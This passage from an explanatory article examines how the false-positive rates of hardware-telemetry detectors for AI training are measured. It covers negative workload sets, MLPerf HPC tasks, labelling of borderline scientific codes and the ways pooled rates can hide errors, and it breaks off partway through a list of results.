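# Benchmark workload suites for measuring the false-positive rates of AI training detectors

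## Training detectors and how their false alarms are counted

A training detector is a classifier or statistical test that uses signals from computer hardware to infer whether the hardware is training an AI model. These signals, which engineers call telemetry, include power draw, memory use, clock speed and traffic between chips. A detector can miss a training run or raise a false alarm, for instance by flagging a climate simulation as training. The only way to measure the false-alarm rate is to run the detector on programs other than training, and the result depends on which programs the testers choose. A benchmark workload suite is a fixed, documented collection of such programs. Most candidates come from scientific computing, which has a long tradition of standard test codes.

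### Why rules on training call for a detector

Training sets a model's internal parameters, its weights, by running large amounts of data through the model and correcting the weights after each batch. The most capable models need enormous amounts of computation for this, and some governments have regulated it. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) from October 2023 until its rescission in January 2025. Such a rule covers only training, but the same chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), are also used to answer users' queries with finished models (inference), render film and run simulations. The total number of operations on a cluster is therefore only an upper limit on the training done there.

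Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed monitoring chips to check that large training runs follow the rules, arguing that governments may need to regulate advanced machine learning development within their borders and verify each other's compliance. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that cloud companies distinguish training from other computing, which they called workload classification. They thought observable properties could probably separate scientific computing from AI, but warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a false positive can lead to a report to a regulator. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, listed as an open question whether anyone can reliably sort workloads into training, inference and non-AI work.

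Scientific computing is the work most at risk of a mistaken flag. It uses the same chips as deep learning, because both consist largely of parallel arithmetic on big arrays of numbers, and it runs at a similar scale. Heim and colleagues suggested ignoring the vast majority of jobs and looking for signs of the largest training runs, which in 2024 included tens of thousands of chips, fairly constant utilisation, regular patterns of communication between machines and little internet traffic. Such a filter quickly rules out a studio rendering on a few dozen GPUs, but it is much less likely to rule out a climate model that fills a national supercomputer for a week, because that job shows most of the same signs.

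### From sensor to verdict

Training detectors differ in what they measure. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses counters that Nvidia builds into its GPUs. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses a current probe clamped around the power cables of a single GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector designed for the power meter of a whole datacentre and tests it on simulated power traces.

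Rahman and Tajdari's system reads nine counters once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the host computer. It then divides the record into short windows and gives one verdict for each. The main results use 30-second windows, with a new one starting every 15 seconds.

For each window, the software computes 166 features. Most are simple statistics, such as the mean and spread of each signal. Others describe how signals change over time: how closely the power signal resembles itself a few seconds earlier, whether it repeats at a regular interval, and whether memory use is climbing. These time patterns matter because levels alone do not reliably distinguish training from inference. Of 286 inference set-ups that Rahman and Tajdari examined, 101 had a ratio of arithmetic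 to memory traffic within the range of training.

The features go into a random forest, a collection of decision trees (here 400) that together produce a score, the probability that the GPU is training. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the window. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and the threshold can be changed without refitting the model. A regulator looking for covert training would accept more false alarms to miss less of it, while a cloud company would rather avoid flagging legitimate customers.

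The version that Rahman and Tajdari propose for deployment uses one forest to decide whether a workload is machine learning and a second to decide whether machine-learning work is training or inference. Gargiulo and Kulp split the decision the same way. If the first forest mistakes a scientific simulation for machine learning, the second has to label it as training or inference, although Rahman and Tajdari fitted that forest only on records of those two kinds of work.

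| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Nine counters on the GPU | Current probe on one GPU's power cables | Datacentre power meter (simulated) |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | 20 (2 are enough) |
| Window | 5 to 60 seconds | 5 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Features | 166, on levels and time patterns | 30, mostly on frequency content | Strength of each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second, over time |
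| Score | Random forest | Random forest | Average strength of the best steady or slowly drifting cycle |
| Verdict | Machine learning or not, then training or inference | AI or not, then training or inference | Training-like cycle present or absent |

Each type of sensor has a drawback. On-chip counters supply many signals at once, but Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them. An inspector's own probe avoids that problem but yields only one signal. The sampling rate also limits what a sensor can record, because it needs more than two readings per cycle to capture a repeating pattern accurately. A counter that reports once a second will lose or distort any pattern that repeats more often than every two seconds.

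Kimpson and colleagues compute their score by tracking the strongest frequencies in five minutes of power readings, rather than with a forest. Their software splits the readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how far each frequency in a frame stands out from the rest of the band. It then searches for the path from frame to frame that keeps to the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for each jump. The score is the average strength along the best path minus those penalties. To set the threshold, they scored simulated datacentres whose main load was inference and took the value that only 1% of those traces exceeded, so the false-alarm rate for that particular load is 1% by construction.

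### The training step and the simulation time step

Training is a loop of training steps. Each step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of data through the model. Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, which draws a lot of power and, according to Monfared and colleagues, makes up over 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models. The backward pass then works out how each weight should change. It takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so Rahman and Tajdari estimate that training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

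When many GPUs train one model, each typically processes its own share of the batch, and they must combine their results before the weights can change. The GPUs do little arithmetic during this exchange. In the published measurements behind Kimpson and colleagues' model, power drops by about 30% while the chips synchronise, computation fills 55–80% of each step, and the cycle repeats about once a second. No GPU can continue until the slowest has delivered its results, so power draw rises and falls across the whole cluster at once, and the cycle should be visible at the datacentre's meter. The cycle's timing drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested.

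Each training step ends with the optimiser update, which changes the weights. The update moves a lot of data and does little arithmetic, so memory speed probably limits it. Gargiulo and Kulp found that it causes a brief, deep dip in power. They consider this dip the most distinctive sign of training, since inference has no backward pass or update. Slower sensors may miss it. Kimpson and colleagues read a single GPU's power through Nvidia's counters and saw the training rhythm change a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts.

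Simulations also run in a loop. A molecular dynamics code computes the forces on every atom, moves the atoms forward by a tiny time step, and repeats. A climate or fluid code does much the same for the cells of a grid. On a large machine, each GPU usually holds one region of space, and at every time step it must fetch the atoms or cells along its borders from neighbouring GPUs. Many codes also need a sum over the whole machine, for example to choose a safe length for the next time step. The chips therefore alternate between heavy arithmetic and communication, in step with one another, sometimes for days.

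How closely a simulation's power use resembles that of training depends on the program and its input. Many molecular dynamics runs complete hundreds of time steps a second, far too fast for a datacentre meter to measure each one. A large fluid simulation can take a second or more per step, which is close to the length of a training step, but the same code would run faster on a smaller grid. Each test workload is therefore defined as one program with one kind of input. Simulations usually have no optimiser, but memory speed also limits parts of many scientific codes, and power can dip during those parts too.

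Counting operations by numerical precision would probably help a good deal, because AI work commonly uses low-precision numbers. Heim and colleagues note that these counts would separate AI work from most scientific computing, but that cloud companies don't usually collect such detailed telemetry on individual customers. None of the three detectors above uses it. Without it, a detector has to rely on differences in level and timing that may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes this point about training and inference, which may become harder to separate as their computation converges, and it applies equally to training and simulation.

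### Counting the errors

In an invented example, testers run a detector on 1,000 windows of training and 2,000 windows of other work. The results fit in a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Detector flags it | Detector does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 950 (true positives) | 50 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Other work | 60 (false positives) | 1,940 (true negatives) | 2,000 |

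Recall is the share of training windows that the detector flags, here 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-training windows that it flags, here 60 out of 2,000, or 3%. Some papers give specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 950 out of 1,010, or 94%. Unlike the false-positive rate, which is calculated only from non-training windows, precision depends on how much training the test contains.

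A false-positive rate also needs a unit, such as a window or a run. A day-long run contains 288 five-minute windows. If a detector flags 1% of innocent windows and its errors are independent, it has a 1 − 0.99²⁸⁸, or about 94%, chance of flagging an innocent day-long run at least once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from successive windows before raising an alarm about a run, and they set that alarm to a false-positive rate of 0.1% per run. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a workload that resembles training in one window will often resemble it in the next, so a few workloads can produce most of the false alarms.

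The collection of non-training workloads behind the rate is the negative set. If workload *i* supplies a share *wᵢ* of its windows, and the detector flags a fraction *fᵢ* of them, then

FPR = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ = Σ wᵢfᵢ

The pooled rate is thus a weighted average, and the testers choose the weights, even if unintentionally. Counting windows gives a long run more weight than a short one, while counting runs gives both the same weight. For example, the 2,000 windows in the table might have come from an idle GPU (40% of windows, 0% flagged), inference (35%, 1% flagged), rendering (15%, 1% flagged) and molecular dynamics (10%, 25% flagged). The pooled rate would then be 0 + 0.0035 + 0.0015 + 0.025 = 0.03, the 3% above, and molecular dynamics would account for 50 of the 60 false positives.

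If the testers had left out molecular dynamics, they would have reported 10 false positives in 1,800 windows, or 0.6%. At a computing centre where molecular dynamics makes up 70% of the windows and the other three workloads 10% each, the overall rate would be 17.7%. The detector, its threshold and its false-positive rate on each workload are the same in all three cases.

Such gaps can be much wider. In another simulated test, Kimpson and colleagues set the thresholds of three decision rules to give a 1% false-positive rate on inference, then applied the rules to five loads that were not training, including a loop of non-AI computation with a training-like cycle. Every rule flagged each of the five loads in at least 97% of traces. The researchers generated the loop by slightly altering their model of training, so the 97% does not estimate the rate for real scientific codes. But 1% and 97%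 are both correct false-positive rates for the same rules at the same thresholds. A false-positive rate depends on both the detector and the negative set, so a reader can interpret it only by knowing which workloads the set contains and their shares.

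## Which flagged workloads count as errors

A flagged workload is a false positive only if it lies outside the detector's target, so testers have to define the target before they can compute a false-positive rate. For example, someone collecting scientific programs for a negative set could easily include CosmoFlow, a standard supercomputer benchmark that trains a neural network on cosmology data. Flagging it is correct if the target is any AI training, but an error if the target is only training general-purpose models above a compute threshold.

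Testers should finalize the workload labels before they see the detector's output. Otherwise they can relabel a wrongly flagged workload as training, which turns a false positive into a correct detection and lowers the reported false-positive rate.

### What the detector is meant to find

Rahman and Tajdari treat any training as the detection target, from a small image classifier to language models with 70 billion parameters. A reporting rule such as Executive Order 14110 covers only the very largest training runs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead targets any work that the chips' operator has not declared.

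Kimpson clamped a current probe to one GPU, fitted a model only to recordings of declared work (inference and idling), and flagged whatever looked different. While the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs, such as large matrix multiplications, this monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson counts those alarms as correct. If the monitor were meant to detect training, they would all be false positives. Kimpson also ran a conventional training classifier on the same recordings, and it raised no alarms.

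### The MLPerf HPC tasks

CosmoFlow belongs to MLPerf HPC (high-performance computing), a suite run by the industry consortium MLCommons that measures how fast supercomputers can train neural networks for science. The paper *MLPerf HPC* (Farrell, Emani and colleagues, 2021) describes the suite's first two tasks, CosmoFlow and DeepCAM. MLCommons added OpenCatalyst in version 1.0 and OpenFold in version 3.0 (MLCommons, 2023). All four are training workloads, so none belongs in the negative set of a detector that looks for any training.

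| | CosmoFlow | DeepCAM | OpenCatalyst | OpenFold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2020 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 |
| Prediction | Four properties of the universe, from maps of dark matter | Location of cyclones and atmospheric rivers in climate data | Energy and forces in groups of atoms | 3D structure of a protein |
| Model | 3D convolutional network with eight layers | Convolutional encoder-decoder | DimeNet++, a graph network | Copy of AlphaFold 2, 97 million parameters |
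| Training data | Cosmology simulations, 5.1 TB in total | Climate simulations, 8.8 TB in total | Open Catalyst 2020 | OpenProteinSet and Protein Data Bank |
| Quality target | Mean error below 0.124 | Overlap with the correct regions above 0.82 | Mean force error of 0.036 | Structural accuracy score of 0.8 |

The main result is the time to train. The clock starts when the program first touches the data, even to copy it to local storage, and stops when the model reaches the quality target. Training involves chance, so submitters repeat it (ten times for CosmoFlow, five for DeepCAM), drop the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest. In the first round, CosmoFlow took 365 minutes on 64 Nvidia V100 GPUs and 34 minutes on 512. DeepCAM took 139 minutes on 64 of the same GPUs and 12 minutes on 1,024. Version 1.0 added a second metric, the number of models trained per minute when a supercomputer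 trains many copies of a model at once (MLCommons, *MLPerf Training*). The copies don't have to run in sync, so a power meter for the whole building would probably not show a single clear rhythm.

Most submissions in the first round used data parallelism, which splits only the batch among the chips. This stops working when the batch becomes too large for the model to learn well. For CosmoFlow the limit was 512 samples under the standard rules, so a team using 8,192 processors of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer without GPUs, split each sample among 16 processors. Neighbouring processors then had to exchange the cells along their borders, as they do in a fluid simulation. OpenFold has a limit of 256 samples. *ScaleFold* (Zhu, Nowaczynski and colleagues, 2024) also divided the work on each protein among several chips, and finished the task in 7.51 minutes on 2,080 Nvidia H100 GPUs, starting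 from a partly trained model as the benchmark requires.

These tasks can look very different from language-model training. In the original OpenFold code, matrix multiplications and convolutions took only 24% of the running time, while operations limited by memory speed took 65%. Farrell and colleagues' throughput figures imply about 12 training steps a second for CosmoFlow on 64 GPUs and 1.8 for DeepCAM, both outside the band of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second that Kimpson, Baker and Graham's datacentre detector searches. But *Benchmarking Machine Learning Applications on Heterogeneous Architecture using Reframe* (Rae, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports a DeepCAM run on four newer GPUs with slow storage, where computation filled only 13.5% of the time. Each step took about 2.3 seconds on average, which puts the step rate inside the band. So a given detector won't necessarily flag a workload labelled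 "training" on every machine.

All four tasks also use far less compute than the regulatory threshold. Even at peak 16-bit speed, 2,080 H100s could perform only about 10²¹ operations in 7.51 minutes, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold in Executive Order 14110.

MLPerf HPC appears to be dormant. Its last results came out in November 2023. The organisers cancelled version 4.0 for lack of submissions and planned to close their working group, according to MLCommons' *October 21, 2024 HPC Working Group Meeting* (2024). They proposed moving the codes to the consortium's Science group. MLCommons (2024) postponed that merger in November, but by the following February the Science group was discussing how to handle the merged benchmarks and code (minutes, MLCommons, 2025). MLCommons' *2026 Summary* (2026) covers the group's work on weather models, protein design and a taxonomy of benchmarks,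 but does not mention a new MLPerf HPC round. The main MLPerf Training suite is still active, and MLCommons (2026) released results for version 6.0 in June.

Testers can still use the MLPerf HPC codes, and a suite that no longer changes makes it easier to compare detectors over several years. Testers should specify the reference version of each task, because the suite's "open" division lets submitters change the model and the training method. One DeepCAM team, for example, stopped updating 260 of the network's 301 layers towards the end of training. However, an unchanging suite will represent current scientific machine learning less and less well as it ages.

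### Three labels and two false-positive rates

To serve both a broad and a narrow target, a test suite needs at least three labels:

- **Non-training:** no neural network's weights change. Ordinary simulations, rendering and inference belong here, as do the many benchmark codes that contain no machine learning.
- **Training outside the rule:** weights change, but the rule does not cover the run. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, all four MLPerf HPC tasks belong here.
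- **Training inside the rule:** weights change and the rule covers the run.

Testers need records of the whole run to separate the two kinds of training, because they cannot tell from a 30-second window of telemetry how many operations the run will use in total or whether the finished model will be general-purpose.

Two false-positive rates follow. Let *f*ₙ be the share of non-training windows that the detector flags, and *f*ₒ the share it flags of training outside the rule. Let *s* be the proportion of training among all windows outside the rule. Then

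FPR for any training = *f*ₙ

FPR for the rule = (1 − *s*) *f*ₙ + *s* *f*ₒ

The two false-positive rates differ widely in Rahman and Tajdari's results. Their classifier flagged 98.90% of training windows, and its false-positive rate for any training is 3.06%. Under a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, however, every flag on their training is an error, because their 1,404 runs took only about 117 GPU-hours in total and all fall below it. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that training's share of the windows, *s*, was between 54% and 65%. With those values, the same detector output gives a false-positive rate of about 55–65% for the rule.

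That data set contains an unusual amount of training. If training outside the rule made up 10% of the windows, the rate for the rule would be 12.6%, and at 1% it would be 4.0%. Choosing these shares is part of the wider problem of weighting the suite.

Under the narrow definition, a detector's false-positive rate rises as it gets better at finding small training runs. A regulator with a compute threshold would therefore need a second step after detection, such as multiplying the number of flagged chips by their running time and peak speed. That calculation would clear the OpenFold run. The regulator's false-positive rate should then cover both steps together, with a whole run as the unit.

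### One complete optimiser step per window

Labels for whole runs are too coarse for a detector that classifies activity every few seconds. Kimpson counts a window as training if it holds at least one complete optimiser step, and excludes windows with only part of a step from the detection rates. The criterion comes from Gargiulo and Kulp, who ensured each of their five-second training recordings contained at least one full optimiser update. It works well for a language model that completes a step every second or so, but less well for training with pauses or long steps.

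DeepCAM's training has long pauses without updates. On 64 GPUs of Cori, a supercomputer in California, it spent 36.3% of its time checking the model against test data. Farrell and colleagues' figures imply that each check lasted a little over a minute, or about 13 five-second windows in a row. Copying data to local storage took up to another 20% of the time in some submissions. An inspector who followed up a flag on any of these windows would find a training run in progress, yet the definition, read literally, makes the windows non-training and the flag a false positive. It makes more sense to label such windows as pauses in training and leave them out of both false-positive rates.

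Long steps cause the opposite problem. Many developers use gradient accumulation, in which the chips process several small batches before making one update. MLCommons' Science group found it to be the most important way to reduce communication between GPUs when training Stormer, a weather model. Gargiulo and Kulp had to reduce the number of small batches for three of their 17 language models so that a full step would fit into five seconds. An operator has no reason to do the same. If a step takes 20 seconds, no five-second window can hold all of it, so no window from the entire training run counts as training. A window must be at least twice as long as a step to be sure of containing a whole one, wherever the window starts. Five seconds is only just enough for DeepCAM on Rae and colleagues' slow storage.

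It is also unclear whether a workload's updates have to last for it to count as training. Kimpson included runs that performed every step of training but discarded every update, so the model learned nothing. The monitor flagged every window, just as it did for real training. Kimpson counts these runs as training, which is reasonable for a test of hardware signals, but a rule about finished models might not cover them.

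### Workloads on the border of training

The definition is harder to apply in scientific computing, where many programs compute gradients and make updates without training a neural network. This problem didn't arise in either study, because all of the training workloads were language models and the non-AI programs were much simpler. A small amendment settles most cases: a window counts as training if it contains at least one complete update *to the weights of a neural network*. The table compares the two versions.

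| Workload | Complete optimiser step? | Network weights change? | Suggested label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation that calls a trained network | No | No | Non-training |
| Simulation that trains a surrogate as it runs | In some windows | In the same windows | Training in those windows |
| Variational weather assimilation | Yes, if the window is long enough | No | Non-training, separate stratum |
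| Full-waveform inversion | Yes, if the window is long enough | No | Non-training, separate stratum |
| Differentiable simulation | Yes, when used for optimisation | Only if it includes a network being trained | Depends on what the optimiser changes |

A molecular dynamics code can use a trained neural network to predict the forces on atoms. This is inference, because the weights stay fixed. But many of these networks predict energy, and the code then calculates the forces from how the energy changes as each atom moves, which requires a backward pass through the network at every time step. This pass takes roughly half the arithmetic of the backward pass in training, because the code doesn't need gradients for the weights. No optimiser update follows, so a detector that relies on the dip in power during the update should be less likely to mistake this workload for training than one that relies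 on the extra energy of the backward pass.

**Surrogates trained during a simulation.** Some simulations use their own output to train a surrogate, a network that imitates a computationally demanding part of the calculation, and retrain it when conditions change. The GPU therefore alternates between physics and training. Testers can label each window correctly if the program logs the start and end of every optimiser step, but they also need a rule for labelling the whole run, such as counting it as training if it includes a single lasting update. Kimpson tested a similar pattern as an evasion strategy, in which an operator hid bursts of training, 5 to 240 seconds long, within declared inference. Kimpson's monitor caught all 188 bursts that could be scored. A detector that does equally well on surrogates will flag many legitimate scientists. Those flags are errors if the detector is meant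 to find only training above a threshold, but not if it is meant to find any training.

**Variational weather assimilation.** Forecasting centres use this method to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, from which the next forecast starts. In its four-dimensional form, the program looks for the starting state *x* that minimises

J(x) = ½ (x − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − x_b) + ½ Σₜ (yₜ − Hₜ(Mₜ(x)))ᵀ Rₜ⁻¹ (yₜ − Hₜ(Mₜ(x)))

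The first term penalises distance from the previous forecast, x_b. The second penalises disagreement with the observations yₜ at each time *t*. Mₜ runs the weather model forward from *x*, and Hₜ converts the result into what the instruments should have measured. B and Rₜ describe the uncertainty in the forecast and the observations. In each iteration, the program runs the model forward, runs a derivative version of it backward to obtain the gradient of J, and adjusts *x*. These are the same three phases as in a training step, so the workload would count as training under the original definition. But *x* is the state of the atmosphere at one moment, and the program does not train a neural network.

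Geophysicists use **full-waveform inversion** to map rock underground. They send seismic waves into the earth, record the echoes and search for the map that best reproduces the recordings. For each wave source, the program simulates the wave, then sends the mismatch with the recording backward through the simulation to compute a gradient. Different GPUs usually handle different sources and add up their gradients before updating the map, much as in data-parallel training. Some versions even use PyTorch, a standard deep learning library, and Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks. On a large survey, one iteration can take many minutes. The original definition would therefore count a small inversion as training but not a large one, only because the large one's steps don't fit into the window.

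Both methods are likely to be hard negatives. Testers should report results for each separately, so that readers who would label them differently can recalculate the overall false-positive rate.

**Differentiable simulators** can calculate how their results depend on their inputs, so an optimiser can improve the inputs step by step. An engineer might use one to adjust the shape of a wing, which is not training, or to train a network that controls the aircraft. If the simulator does most of the computation in both cases, the telemetry could be nearly identical. Testers can therefore get the label only from the program's code or settings, which they should store with the recording.

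## What published detectors have been tested on

Four papers from 2026 report how training detectors behave on workloads other than training. None names a production scientific application, such as a climate model or a molecular dynamics package, among those workloads. Their error rates come mostly from inference, idle chips and short test programs, so they are weak evidence of how often a detector would flag a real simulation.

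| Study | Negative set | Scientific computing in it | False-positive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 352 inference runs and 185 other runs | 65 runs, including Fourier transforms and n-body simulation | 3.06% of windows |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 170 inference recordings and 250 non-AI recordings | Single operations, such as a Fourier transform | No overall rate; an extra detection rule adds 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points |
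| Kimpson | Inference, idling and simple non-AI programs on one GPU | Single operations, such as matrix multiplication | 0% to 100%, depending on the detector and the workload |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated inference and five simulated look-alikes of training | None | 1% on inference, by construction; at least 97% on the look-alikes |

### How a pooled rate can hide errors

Rahman and Tajdari report an accuracy of 98.2% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. About two-thirds of their 537 negative runs are inference. The others are 65 runs of scientific computing, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of rendering or video processing, 34 of idle chips and 14 of miscellaneous programs. They don't break down the false-positive rate by type of work.

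A pooled rate does set an upper limit for each type. Because the pooled rate is a weighted average, one type's contribution *wf* (its share of the windows times the fraction flagged) cannot exceed the whole, so

f ≤ FPR / w

The error rate reaches this limit only if the detector makes no mistakes on anything else. Rahman and Tajdari do not give the number of windows for each type of work, so the table below assumes that every run supplies the same number.

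| Type of work | Runs | Share of negative runs | Highest false-positive rate compatible with 3.06% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model inference | 264 | 49.2% | 6.2% |
| Scientific computing | 65 | 12.1% | 25.3% |
| Image-classification inference | 49 | 9.1% | 33.5% |
| Other inference | 39 | 7.3% | 42.1% |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 | 6.7% | 45.6% |
| Rendering and video | 36 | 6.7% | 45.6% |
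| Idle chips | 34 | 6.3% | 48.3% |
| Miscellaneous | 14 | 2.6% | 100% |

The detector's false-positive rate on scientific computing could therefore be anything from 0 to about 25%. The upper limit holds only if the scientific runs were as long as the others. If they were half as long, the limit would be nearly 50%, and if they were twice as long, it would be 14%.

A low pooled false-positive rate doesn't rule out a high rate for a single program. Rahman and Tajdari give the number of non-AI workloads as 16 in one place and 19 in another, and neither fits their stated total of 162 workloads, which includes 93 for training and 40 for inference. Either way, a non-AI workload has 10 to 12 runs on average. If the detector flagged every window of one such workload, the pooled rate would rise by only about 2 percentage points, so the detector could flag one simulation code every time and still have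 a pooled rate of 3.06%.

Testers can lower a pooled false-positive rate without improving the detector by adding easy negatives, which are workloads it almost never flags. This is called dilution. Idle chips are one example, but Rahman and Tajdari used so few that their rate would still be at most 3.3% without the idle runs. Inference affects their result more because there is so much of it, but it may not be easy. Most of the false positives could come from inference, in which case the detector would do better on scientific workloads than the pooled rate suggests.

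Kimpson provides a measured example of dilution. Kimpson fitted a version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to recordings from a GPU, then ran it as a continuous monitor on the same GPU for 9.8 hours of workloads other than training. The monitor raised three false alarms, all during the 0.475 hours when a language model was generating text, so the false-alarm rate for text generation was 6.3 an hour. The GPU was idle for 85% of the 9.8 hours, and the rate averaged over the whole period was 0.3 an hour. Kimpson avoids this dilution by reporting each workload separately.

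Accuracy is even less informative than a pooled false-positive rate, because it also counts missed training. Gargiulo and Kulp sorted 930 recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with an accuracy of 96.6%, which implies about 32 wrong labels. They also report a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.955. F1 combines the precision and recall for one class into a single number, and the macro average gives all three classes equal weight. The paper has no confusion matrix, so a reader can't tell how many of the 32 errors were false alarms about training. Two invented sets of errors show how much this matters:

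| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Inference labelled as training | 32 | 0 |
| Training labelled as inference | 0 | 16 |
| Non-AI work labelled as inference | 0 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Macro-averaged F1 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| False-positive rate for training | 7.6% | 0% |

Both cases match the published figures. In case A, the detector flags 19% of all inference recordings as training. In case B, it never raises a false alarm about training, because it confuses non-AI work with inference, and neither is training.

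### Short programs in place of full applications

The scientific workloads in these studies are also much simpler than the programs that supercomputers mostly run. Rahman and Tajdari name only two examples, the fast Fourier transform and n-body simulation. Many scientific programs use the fast Fourier transform as one step among several. An n-body simulation calculates how bodies such as stars move under their mutual attraction, and programmers often write small versions of it as test programs.

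Gargiulo and Kulp used 25 non-AI workloads. One is an idle GPU, and each of the others repeats a single kernel, a small routine that runs on the GPU:

- four kinds of matrix multiplication;
- two kinds of Fourier transform;
- multiplication of a vector by a sparse matrix, one that consists mostly of zeros;
- four operations common in neural networks, such as convolution;
- thirteen routines that move, sort, combine or generate data.

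They recorded each workload ten times, for five seconds each time, so the non-AI part of the negative set totals about 21 minutes. Kimpson recorded about 2.4 hours of non-AI work, but it is just as simple: large matrix multiplications, loops limited by memory speed, and decoys that repeat at regular intervals.

A kernel can show how a detector responds to one phase of a scientific program. Fourier transforms and sparse matrices are reasonable choices because both are common in simulations. But a single kernel run in a loop produces a much steadier signal, because it lacks the alternation between phases that makes training stand out. This is particularly important for Gargiulo and Kulp's detector, which ignores the overall level of the current and uses its frequency content and changes over time. Within one time step, a molecular dynamics code might calculate the forces between nearby atoms,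 run a Fourier transform for the long-range forces and then exchange data with other GPUs. The detector could label each kernel correctly in isolation and still flag the full sequence as training.

The tests were also limited in scale. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded one GPU at a time, as did Kimpson. Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight, always in a single machine. As a result, none of these negative sets includes a simulation that exchanges data between machines, which is when a simulation most resembles data-parallel training.

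The recordings are also short. Rahman and Tajdari's runs average about five GPU-minutes, so the 65 scientific runs probably total five to six GPU-hours. A production simulation can run for days, and its behaviour changes as it loads data, saves its state or refines its grid. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that real datacentres run a wider range of work than they tested, and they mention inference for many users at once, data-processing pipelines and predictive analytics as gaps. Full simulation codes are another gap.

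### Programs outside the detector's corpus

A negative set can also be too easy because the detector has already learned from the same programs. Rahman and Tajdari tested their forest with five-fold cross-validation. They kept all windows from one run in the same fold, but the data used to fit the forest could include other runs of the same program. The 3.06% therefore mainly describes programs the forest had already been fitted to.

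In a harder test, they left out every run of one workload, fitted the forest to the rest and tested it on the missing workload. Average accuracy was 97.6%. The corpus contains 90 or 93 undisguised workloads, depending on which count of non-AI workloads is right. The average error of 2.4% could mean that the detector got about two workloads completely wrong and all the others completely right, or that it made small errors on many workloads, which would be much less worrying for any one group of users. The paper does not give results for individual workloads.

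The paper also reports that the detector is 100% accurate on new, undisguised runs if it was fitted to data from the same GPU models. This is hard to reconcile with the 3.06%, because none of the negatives is disguised, so 100% accuracy would imply no false positives. The 100% may refer to whole runs and the 3.06% to windows, but the paper does not explain the difference.

Kimpson tested a detector on language-model inference from outside the corpus that its developers built. Inference has two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its speed is limited mainly by memory speed. Kimpson ran a small model of 168 million parameters on an H200, the same type of GPU that Gargiulo and Kulp used, and recorded each phase separately.

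Kimpson then rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's forests from their published recordings. The first forest uses only the 930 honest recordings. To make the detector harder to evade, the second also uses 680 recordings in which the researchers disguised training as inference. Kimpson applied both forests, at their default threshold, to the new recordings.

| Workload | Windows | Flagged by the first forest | Flagged by the second forest |
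|---|---|---|---|
| Decode | 850 | 0% | 0% |
| Prefill | 170 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Decode and prefill together | 1,020 | 0.4% | 16.7% |

The second forest flagged every prefill window as training. It still passed Kimpson's overall check, which allowed a false-positive rate of up to 20%, because the set contained five times as much decode as prefill. With equal amounts of each, the rate would have been 50% and the forest would have failed. Kimpson also had 6,334 windows from an idle GPU. If the check had included them and the forest had flagged none of them, the pooled rate would have fallen to 2.3%, which is lower than Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06%.

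This failure is surprising because prefill was not new to either forest. All of Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings are prefill-style passes, from 17 models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Kimpson's model was much smaller but did the same kind of computation. The disguised training recordings probably explain why the two forests differed. They are labelled "training" but consist partly, and in some cases almost entirely, of ordinary inference passes, so fitting a forest to them makes it more likely to treat inference as training. A developer who hardens a detector against evasion should therefore remeasure its false-positive rate.

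The 100% may not be a general rate for prefill, because all 170 windows came from one run of about 14 minutes on one model. Kimpson also used a lower sampling rate and different filtering from Gargiulo and Kulp, and the rebuilt detector reached only 91% accuracy on their recordings, compared with the published 97%. But when Kimpson fitted another forest to 300 new recordings, made to Gargiulo and Kulp's design on the same GPU and probe as the prefill run, it also flagged all of the prefill. A forest whose examples included windows from that run flagged only 4%, so the rate depended heavily on whether the developer had included that particular workload.

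Gargiulo and Kulp saw a smaller version of this effect in their own data. To catch training hidden among inference, they added a rule that detects the kind of brief, deep dip in current that a weight update causes. If the forest labels a recording as inference but the rule finds such a dip, the detector changes the label to training. They set the rule's threshold at the lowest value that changed none of their honest inference or non-AI recordings, so the rule could not add false alarms on those recordings.

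They then set the threshold on some of the recordings and tested the rule on the rest. The increase in the false-alarm rate depended on the forest:

- 0.6 percentage points for the forest fitted only to honest recordings;
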